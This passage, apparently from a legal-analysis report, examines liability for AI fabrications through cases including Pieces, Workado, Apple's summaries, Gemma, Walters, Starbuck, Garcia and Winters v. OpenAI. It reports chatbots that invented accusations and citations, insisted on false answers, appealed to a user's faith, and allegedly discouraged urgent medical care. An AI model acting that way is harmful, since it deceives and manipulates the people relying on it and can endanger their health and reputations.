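A measured rate also applies only to one version of a model and one version of a test. When Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from its test in October 2026, most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. A company that updated its model every month would need 300,000 new answers a month to keep claiming a rate of one in 100,000, unless it could show that the update did not affect the relevant answers.

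### Rates that could support a legal test

Courts and regulators could use the rate of invented citations most easily, because the other side's expert can repeat the search. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same 92 requests, so each model can be compared with its peers. But they modelled the requests on filings that had already gone wrong, so the rate might be lower in lawyers' ordinary use.

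The news study could also support a peer comparison, because journalists graded four assistants against the same criteria. It would be a poor basis for a fixed limit, because its results range from 20 to 81 percent depending on how serious a problem has to be to be counted.

Tests designed to provoke errors cannot show how often a product fails in normal use. *HalluScore* (2026), for example, uses Arabic questions chosen because they tend to cause fabrication. Claude Sonnet gave false answers to 36 percent of them and OpenAI's o3 to more than 80 percent.

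Such tests can still help a claimant prove a reasonable alternative design under the risk-utility test. Demir found half as many wrong citations when accepting the best generative model's answer only if a decision model like Jev agreed with it. The decision models cost less than a tenth as much to run as that generative model, but a person has to review the cases where the two disagree.

Whether a strict numerical limit is feasible depends mostly on how much work it takes to check each output. A program can look up 300,000 citations in a database of court decisions, so a limit of one invented case per 100,000 citations would be testable. For hospital summaries, a qualified person would have to compare each statement with the patient's record, and testing even a limit of one error per 1,000 summaries would require 3,000 summaries without an error.

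## Accuracy claims and withdrawn features: Pieces, Workado, Apple and Google

A company can face legal action over an error rate it advertises even if nobody could successfully sue over the errors themselves. Deception law, which includes state consumer protection statutes and the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids businesses to make false or misleading claims about what they sell. Regulators do not have to prove that a product is defective or has hurt anyone. In 2024 and 2025 they used deception law against two AI companies, Pieces Technologies and Workado, over their advertised accuracy figures. In 2025 Apple and Google each withdrew an AI feature, without being ordered to, because the feature had produced a few conspicuous false statements.

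### Pieces: one severe error in 100,000

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of a patient's condition and treatment, typically three or four sentences long. Doctors and nurses use the summaries when they hand patients over to colleagues. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1 percent, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Later that year it was advertising a rate below 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*.

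The second figure is one-hundredth of the first. The August announcement also gives the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign, so somebody may have mistaken a fraction for a percentage. But the software may have improved, as the company's chief executive had predicted. By September 2024 the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, so the difference between the two rates matters a great deal.

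| Severe hallucination rate | Status | Severe errors in 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Claimed in August 2023 | Fewer than 5,400 |
| Below 0.001% | Claimed later in 2023 | Fewer than 54 |
| Below 0.0001% | Goal announced in August 2023 | 5 at most |

The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries per patient. A severe error rate of just under 0.1 percent per summary could have affected as many as one patient in 72. Pieces compared its rate with studies that had found serious factual errors in up to 10 percent of patients' medical records. That comparison favors the software, because a full record contains far more statements than a four-sentence summary.

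It is harder to know what Pieces counted as an error. The company used its own system to classify hallucinations by severity, and its announcement does not define "severe". People also supervised the AI's output, so the rate does not measure the AI alone. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 summaries. Pieces had certainly written that many, but somebody would also have had to check them all. A hospital executive quoted in the announcement said clinicians seldom edited the summaries, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a busy doctor may miss a mistake.

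On 18 September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office's press release calls the advertised metrics "likely inaccurate" and says they may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were supplying patient data to the company (Office of the Texas Attorney General, 2024). The release doesn't estimate the true error rate, so readers cannot tell whether Paxton believed it was two in 100,000 or two in 100.

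Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024), but Pieces paid nothing. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* adds that the company must explain more clearly how it describes its tools' performance and how the tools could lead to harm. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

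Pieces denied any wrongdoing and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, and there was no evidence of any danger to the public. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries.

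The lack of a shared definition of "severe" is a reason not to advertise such a precise figure, because a hospital cannot compare one company's rate with another's, and a company can lower its own rate by reclassifying some of its errors. No court decided whether the figure was accurate. Pieces kept selling its software, and in 2025 it won a contract with MetroHealth, an Ohio hospital system.

### Workado: accurate on the wrong kind of text

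Workado sold a detector that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its errors were misclassifications rather than fabrications, but the legal problem was similar. Until June 2024, the company advertised the detector's accuracy as 98 percent, and in some places as 98.3 percent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, alleged in its August 2025 *Complaint* that Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3 percent figure came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5 percent, and the model caught only 53.2 percent of AI-written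 passages. The students had published these results online.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53 percent as the detector's accuracy, and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is a little unfair. Accuracy normally means the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, and the complaint uses the word in this way. If the figures of 74.5 and 53.2 percent came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have recognised about 96 percent of the human ones:

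(53.2 + 95.8) ÷ 2 = 74.5

This detector would have wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human writers as using AI, compared with half for a coin toss, a difference that matters to a student whose teacher suspects cheating. But an accuracy of 74.5 percent still means 15 times as many errors as the advertised 98.3 percent.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may not make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, including its reasons for thinking the test data suited the product's expected uses. This requirement directly addresses the original mistake and would be just as useful for a fabrication rate. Workado also had to email its customers about the settlement and report to the agency on its compliance. It paid no money, but the order lasts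 20 years and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The agency refused both requests because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision but does not contain one.

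### Saying nothing is legal

Deception law can hold a company to a rate it has stated. The Workado case also suggests that a true figure can mislead if the company measured it on one kind of use and advertises it for another. For example, an AI developer that measured fabrications on short factual questions could not safely present the result as the error rate of its medical advice.

But the law does not generally make a company state its error rate or keep it below a limit. Workado could comply by deleting the number from its website, without improving the detector or taking it off the market. The settlement with Pieces requires some disclosure but sets no maximum error rate. A company that has never measured its errors may therefore be legally safer than one that publishes an honest but debatable estimate, which gives companies a reason to stay vague. Vagueness is not a complete defence,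 because deception law also covers implied claims, but a regulator would find it much harder to disprove "highly reliable" than "98.3 percent".

Enforcement also depends on access to evidence. The FTC could use test results that the model's developers had put online, but checking Pieces' claim would have required confidential patient records.

Large customers can partly make up for these limits by demanding a guaranteed error rate in their contracts. Pieces made such a guarantee, and a hospital could have sued for breach of contract if the company broke it. Users of a free chatbot lack that bargaining power, as do patients whose hospitals have bought the software.

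### Apple's false headlines

Apple's iPhones can use AI to condense a stack of notifications into a line or two. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary, shown beside its logo, that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded another, in which a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, became "Netanyahu arrested". A third summary called the Spanish tennis player Rafael Nadal Brazilian and said he had come out as gay, when the story was about another player (ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*).

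Apple first promised only to label the summaries more clearly, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to remove the feature, arguing that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". On 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software update (Brome, 2025, *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News*). Other apps kept them. According to Silicon Republic, changes to the remaining summaries included italic type, a warning that the feature was still in testing, and an easier way to turn it off for individual apps.

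Apple brought the suspended news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26, its next major release. It let users choose whether to have them and warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

Nobody could tell from a few false headlines how often Apple's feature failed. Suppose ten million phones each displayed five news summaries a day. At the error rate Pieces advertised, one in 100,000, they would still display 500 false headlines a day, more than enough to provoke complaints. Apple's summaries may have been far less accurate than that.

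The error rate might not have mattered much. A headline is already a summary, so Apple could have shown the publisher's own words with almost no effort and little loss of convenience. Under the Hand formula, a precaution that easy is worth taking even if errors are rare.

### Google's Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google AI models that developers can download and build into their own products. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try it in a web browser through Google's AI Studio site. Fortune (2025) reports that when asked whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a false accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 state senate campaign. Its answer included links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn did not run for the state senate until 1998.

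Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive in a letter on a Thursday, and on Friday night the company announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (WTMA). Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers. That is a weak excuse, because the model was on a public website where people could be expected to ask it factual questions. The court in *Wheels*, the dispute over GM's truck wheels, likewise counted foreseeable misuse as part of normal operation.

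Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* notes that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface. Google also could not take back the copies they had already downloaded. In her second letter, published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn complained that hundreds of other applications were still using the same model. Waymo could update its entire fleet because it owned every car, whereas a company that gives away a model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

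Blackburn also disputed Google's argument, as she described it, that all language models inevitably hallucinate. When someone put the same question to Gemini, Google's main consumer model, it did not invent an accusation. Blackburn concluded that the harm resulted from Google's choices. This resembles the argument for a reasonable alternative design under the risk-utility test, though one question is very little evidence. Google could also reply that Gemini may not be a realistic substitute, since developers choose Gemma partly because they can run it on their own computers. A better alternative might be a version of Gemma that declined to answer questions about crimes by named people unless it had a source.

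Google later offered a newer version of Gemma in AI Studio (Google, *Gemma 4*), and Willison (2026) was using it there by 2 April 2026, five months after the removal.

### Complaints instead of rates

Apple and Google each withdrew a feature when a prominent complainant could immediately show that a damaging statement was false. The BBC could compare Apple's summary with its own story, and Blackburn could point to links that led nowhere. Neither withdrawal followed a finding that errors had become too frequent. Like Intel when it agreed to replace the Pentium, both companies were responding to embarrassment, without a regulator having to act.

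This can work quickly, but it favours people with a public platform. A private citizen whom Gemma had falsely accused of a crime would probably have waited longer than a day for a response, and might never have learned of the accusation. It also works better for errors that are shocking and easy to check. A model that often gave slightly wrong drug doses could do more harm than one that occasionally invented a scandal, yet attract fewer complaints.

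In a similar case in January 2026, Google stopped showing AI summaries for some searches about normal liver blood test results after *The Guardian* reported that the summaries could mislead people with serious liver disease. The newspaper then found that slightly different wordings of the same searches still produced summaries. The fault may well have affected many more searches than journalists had tried.

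Unlike Waymo, Apple and Google did not have to report the fault and the remedy to a regulator, so they could bring their features back without showing that the errors had become rarer.

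## Lawsuits over false and harmful chatbot answers

Complaints can persuade a company to withdraw a feature, but they do not compensate people harmed by false answers, so some have sued. Some plaintiffs argue that the developer was at fault because it was careless or knew the answer was false. Others argue that the chatbot itself is a defective product. Fault claims failed in leading cases in China and the United States, although a Delaware judge let one proceed in July 2026. Defect claims have had more success in their early stages, but most concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or delusions, not chatbots that got a fact wrong.

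### An invented campus in Hangzhou

In June 2025 a Chinese user asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot later promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

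Sources disagree about the date of the ruling. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025 and cites a court notice of 29 December announcing that the judgment had taken effect, so the earlier date is probably right. The court had not released the judgment by February 2026, and its reasoning is known only from summaries.

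The user wanted the court to apply strict liability, which in China covers defective products. The court held that generative AI is a service rather than a product, because it lacks standardised, stable and inspectable quality metrics. It added that strict liability would overburden developers and hold back innovation. The user therefore had to prove that the developer was at fault.

Under the argument about metrics, strict liability depends on whether anyone can measure quality. The argument has some merit, since published fabrication rates vary enormously with the questions and the method of counting. But it is partly circular, because an industry has little reason to agree on a metric until customers or the law demand one. It is also too broad, because a developer could use a program to check whether a university has a campus at a given address or whether a court decision exists, and so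 measure how often its chatbot invents either.

On fault, the court started from China's rules for generative AI services, which require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It read this as a duty of conduct, meaning that a developer has to make a proper effort but does not guarantee that any particular answer is true. The court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot receives huge numbers of unpredictable questions, and that no developer could yet check every answer for accuracy.

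CTILS describes three duties. Developers must screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. They must tell users clearly that answers come from an AI and may be wrong, with conspicuous warnings when a professional question affects someone's safety or property. They must also use the industry's standard technical measures, so that the service is as reliable as the market average. The court decided that this developer had done enough, because it had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, had completed the required government security filings, and could show several layers of safeguards.

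The court does not seem to have compared any error rates, even though a market average is a form of peer comparison. It inferred from the developer's precautions that the chatbot was reliable enough. A company could take all the usual precautions and still have a chatbot that fabricates information twice as often as rival chatbots.

Developers must meet higher technical requirements when a service extends to fields such as health care or psychological counselling. The court did not have to decide how much higher those requirements are. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot "extends" to health care merely because many people ask it about their symptoms.

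The user would have struggled even under strict liability, because he had lost nothing. The invented campus had not affected any decision he made. He also could not enforce the promised payment, because the court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding promise of its own, that the developer had not authorised this one, and that nobody could reasonably rely on it.

That last holding might not protect a business whose chatbot misinforms customers about its own services. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The passenger had relied on the answer and could prove what it cost him, whereas the Hangzhou case lacked both reliance and proof of loss.

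### Walters v. OpenAI

An American case failed for similar reasons. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host connected with the foundation, faced accusations of embezzling its money. Nobody had accused Walters of this. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

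Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) notes that the judge gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

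The first was that ChatGPT had not communicated a defamatory fact. Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes invented things, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him of this. ChatGPT had also learned from text older than the lawsuit. A reasonable reader in his position would therefore have checked the answer before believing it.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such disclaimers are always sufficient, nobody can win a defamation case over a chatbot's answer. The American Enterprise Institute sees a benefit in the ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. But the person falsely accused is usually not the person who read the warning. It would be odd if warning Riehl always took away Walters's rights. The ruling doesn't go that far, because it depended heavily on what Riehl in particular knew.

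The second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the chatbot would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, which he needed to prove negligence.

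Cason also thought that under Walters's rule, no one could operate a chatbot like ChatGPT without being liable for any mistaken output. That is true, but bottlers are also strictly liable for any defect, and they stay in business. The better objection to strict liability here applies only to defamation. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has required at least some fault before a publisher has to pay for a false statement about a matter of public concern, so that fear of honest mistakes does not silence people.

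OpenAI's evidence was about its efforts to reduce errors. Its expert testified, in a passage quoted by the law firm Benesch, that the company "leads the AI industry in attempting to reduce and avoid mistaken ...". Walters called no expert to dispute this. A company can lead in these efforts while its chatbot still makes many errors, so an expert for Walters might have asked how often ChatGPT invented accusations against real people and whether rival chatbots did so less.

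Goldman also warns that if courts judge care by the industry's standards, the biggest company largely sets the standard for itself, and smaller ones may be unable to keep up. Under ordinary negligence law, courts can require more care than an industry customarily takes. In 1932 Learned Hand, who later devised the Hand formula, held the owners of two tugs responsible for not carrying working radios, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them. Courts usually defer more to professional standards, however, and Cason compared OpenAI with publishers of normal skill and experience.

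Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to meet a much stricter test and prove actual malice. A defendant acts with actual malice if it knows a statement is false or recklessly ignores that possibility. Walters could not prove this because nobody at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT had said anything about him.

The third reason concerned damages. Walters admitted that the false accusation had not harmed him, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

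A law clinic at New York University had suggested a different approach in a brief to the court. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, it urged the judge to borrow from product liability and ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false statement. This test, which is close to requiring a reasonable alternative design, would give claimants a realistic way to prove fault without making developers pay for every error. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* warns that if fault could be proved only when somebody was monitoring answers as the chatbot wrote them, people would have no remedy even when a company knew that its chatbot kept repeating the same false accusation.

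### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false statements he says its AI made about him after he had complained about earlier ones. He alleges that he first complained publicly in December 2023 about false statements by Bard, an early Google chatbot, and exchanged emails with a Google employee. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters to the company's legal department. The lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, from 14 August to 17 October 2025, in which Google's AI allegedly invented accusations of sexual assault, criminal convictions and a shooting. Google does not contend that any of these statements are true.

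In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), decided on 24 July, the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Google had relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it on several grounds. Cason ruled in *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, including which warnings Riehl had seen, while the Delaware court had no record of what Google's disclaimers said or who saw them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Above all, Starbuck alleges that Google knew about the problem and did nothing, whereas Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known.

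The decision is a weaker precedent than it may appear. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's account and decide only whether the claim could succeed. Google also agreed to assume, for this motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's case at the outset, but he later lost.

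Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. He says that Google's AI produced a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and a count of 2,843,917 users who had been given false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it. Adams declined to rule out that the AI had access to accurate information about its own design and users. That was generous, because a language model can produce a confession or a precise number as easily as a fake citation, and both the confession and the user count may well be fabrications. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes the theory of malice as "sensational", a word the judge also used.

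Even if the number is right, it is a count and not an error rate. If three million people had asked Google's AI about Starbuck, about 95 percent would have received something false, compared with about 3 percent if 100 million had asked. The count still matters for damages, because a false accusation does more harm when more people read it.

Starbuck argues that a company becomes responsible for a particular error once it has learned of the error and could correct it. He therefore does not need an error rate to prove fault. Preventing every false accusation may be impossible, but stopping a chatbot from discussing crimes by one named person should be fairly easy. At trial he would still have to show that the people at Google responsible for its AI's answers knew the answers were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and a letter to the legal department may or may not be enough to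 prove this.

### Garcia and the line between design and expression

The most important American ruling on chatbot defects came in May 2025, when a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in a lawsuit over a suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became attached to a character on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters, and killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and others.

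The company argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. The court held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). According to Berbari and Laws in *From Code to Courtroom*, Garcia could proceed with her allegations that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content, but she could not base a product claim on the characters' remarks.

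The distinction resembles the one the Ninth Circuit drew between a mushroom guide's paper and its ideas, but the Florida court applied product liability more broadly. It accepted that the harm had come through conversations, but reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A claimant can therefore base a product claim on a feature that led to harmful words, but not on the words themselves.

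Other courts have divided software in a similar way. A federal court in California examined social media apps feature by feature, including age checks and limits on screen time. A court in Kansas allowed a claim that Lyft's ride-hailing app had approved a driver whose face did not match his licence. But a California state court had held in 2023 that Facebook as a whole was more like a service than a product, and no appeals court has settled the question for chatbots.

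The company also argued that its characters' words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. The court let it raise its users' rights but, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and the speech question remains open for later cases.

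### Testing the line on a fabricated fact

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it wrongly says yes. The patient ends up in hospital. The same error can fall on either side of the Florida court's distinction, depending on how the patient describes it in the lawsuit.

| Complaint | Likely side of the line | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was false | Expression | None, for a product claim |
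| The app did not check its answer against a database of drug interactions | Design | The database lists the interaction |
| The developer rewarded the model for guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Probably design | A version that declines such questions when uncertain |
| The app stopped showing warnings in long conversations | Design | Records of what the patient saw |

A good lawyer can blame almost any fabricated answer on a missing safeguard. If courts always accept that argument, the protection for expression will mean very little. They might instead reject it when the safeguard's only purpose is to change what the chatbot says. An age check works the same way whatever the chatbot's characters talk about, but a fact checker is useful only because some answers are false. A court would therefore have to decide that the answer was wrong before it could call a missing fact checker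 a defect.

That objection should not be much of an obstacle for plain facts. Whether two drugs interact dangerously is no more an "idea" than the height of a hill on a flight chart, and a court can decide it without judging anyone's opinion. The objection is stronger for advice that mixes facts with judgment, such as whether a patient should take a drug despite its side effects.

The patient would then have to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented this error, and error rates can help. If an alternative design halves the number of wrong answers, it would have had a 50 percent chance of preventing any given one, assuming it works equally well on all of them. That falls just short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases, but a two-thirds reduction would meet it. The patient would not need error rates if they could show directly that the safeguard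 would have caught the error, for instance because the interaction was already in the database.

Courts have not always required an explanation of why a product failed. In the truck wheel case, the government did not have to show why the wheels broke. Developers may still argue that nobody can point to the faulty part of a model because nobody can explain why it chose particular words. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how this differs from ordinary software, where a person has programmed each action. But running the same questions with and without a safeguard would show the safeguard's effect even if nobody could explain the model's inner workings.

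### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and supplied information about self-harm. Although the title refers to product liability, OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service".

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, brought one of the best-known suits against OpenAI. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely partly on the consumer-expectations test. The test fits their case well because jurors can probably judge without an expert whether a chatbot should discourage a teenager from suicide.

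These cases have little bearing on fabrication, since a chatbot can encourage a suicide without making a false statement. In a more relevant suit from May 2026, Leila Turner-Scott alleges that ChatGPT gave her son, Sam Nelson, a student in California, false information about combining drugs before he died of an overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

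### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) gives the filing date as 21 July, while CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) gives it as 22 July. No court has tested his allegations.

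In June 2024 Winters began asking GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and wrote him a "personalized recovery plan". It repeatedly assured him that his symptoms, which later included tenderness in the groin, were not serious. It allegedly advised him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). It also appealed to his faith, writing in one reply quoted in Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026), "God did not design your body to endlessly fail."

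On 13 July 2025 Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots blocking the arteries in his lungs. He survived. In *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, he says he had had serious symptoms for six weeks and that he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

If this is accurate, ChatGPT made up at least a diagnosis. It may also have made up the figure of eight to ten episodes, which sounds like a medical guideline, though no guideline is known to be its source. The advice may have delayed treatment of clots that Winters already had. It may also have helped cause them, since lying or sitting still for long periods makes clots more likely, and his doctors allegedly blamed his immobility. The second claim could be easier to prove, because he would not have to show that seeing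 a doctor earlier would have led to the right diagnosis.

Winters makes eight claims. The table groups them by legal theory.

| Claim | Main allegation | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep users engaged, without adequate safeguards | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether its design or only its words did the harm |
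| Negligent design | OpenAI did not take reasonable care over safety | What a careful developer would have done by July 2025 |
| Failure to warn | Safety disclaimers faded as the conversations went on | Whether lasting warnings would have sent Winters to a doctor |
| Unauthorised practice of medicine | ChatGPT diagnosed him and planned his treatment | Whether a company "practises medicine" through a chatbot |
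| Breach of California's licensing rules for AI in health care | ChatGPT acted as a medical authority without a licence | Whether recent rules cover earlier conversations |
| Violation of privacy and mental autonomy | ChatGPT built a psychological profile and exploited his religious beliefs | Whether the state constitution protects users against this |
| Negligence by Altman | He neglected his duty to oversee safety | Whether a chief executive owes users a personal duty |

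The licensing theories are unusual because they hardly depend on accuracy. California bars people from practising medicine without a licence even if their diagnoses are correct. Winters relies on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. If he succeeds, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its chatbot makes fewer mistakes than doctors.

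The claims about design and care are more closely tied to the chatbot's performance. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that the plaintiff's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. This would compare a chatbot with the people whose work it replaces, and ArentFox Schiff cites two studies that show how hard that standard would be to apply.

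Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies. Winters used a different product, and a court would also need to know how often doctors make the same mistake with the same information.

In a study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants, chatbots made the right diagnosis in 94 percent of cases when researchers gave them all the details. People who used the chatbots to work through the same kind of case chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with an ordinary internet search. They left out symptoms that a doctor is supposed to ask about, and the chatbots failed to ask. OpenAI could quote the first figure and Winters the second, which is more relevant to a product for the general public.

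OpenAI's later improvements may help Winters. In May 2026 it announced a model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with 71 percent fewer factual problems in its health answers. If that reduction applied evenly, the newer design would have had a 71 percent chance of avoiding any given error, well above the standard of proof. But Winters would have to show that OpenAI could have made similar improvements before his embolism, which happened ten months before the announcement. An average over separate answers may also be a poor guide to a year-long conversation, in which a wrong diagnosis at the start could affect every later answer.

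OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). The company has also argued that chatbots are not the whole explanation for people's medical decisions. The second point is fair, and a jury might well assign Winters part of the responsibility, as the jury did with the driver in the Key Largo Tesla case.

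The first point is weaker. Disclaimers worked in *Walters* because the reader was a journalist who knew that ChatGPT invented things and who checked its answer. Winters says that he believed what ChatGPT told him and that its warnings became rarer as his trust grew. He also alleges that OpenAI had identified "emotional overreliance" as an unresolved risk of GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI foresaw the misuse, as General Motors foresaw that owners would overload its trucks.

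### The remedy Winters wants

Winters seeks compensation and punitive damages. He also wants a court order that would make OpenAI:

- end conversations automatically in a medical emergency
- refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete its training data and anything derived from it
- add comprehensive safety warnings
- suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it.

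Together, these measures go further than most recalls. A carmaker has to repair a defective part but doesn't have to destroy the plans for the car. A chatbot that refused all discussion of diagnosis would also withhold correct answers, some of which presumably send people to hospital in time. Ending the conversation in an emergency could itself be dangerous unless the chatbot first told the user to call for help.

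The audit is the most practical of the proposals, but someone would have to decide what error rate the auditors should accept and what they should compare the chatbot with. Otherwise, the auditors would be setting the legal standard themselves. They could fail ChatGPT Health because it misses half of all emergencies, or pass it because it does no worse than an internet search.

The case has joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. No ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective had emerged by early December 2026.

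### Suits by states

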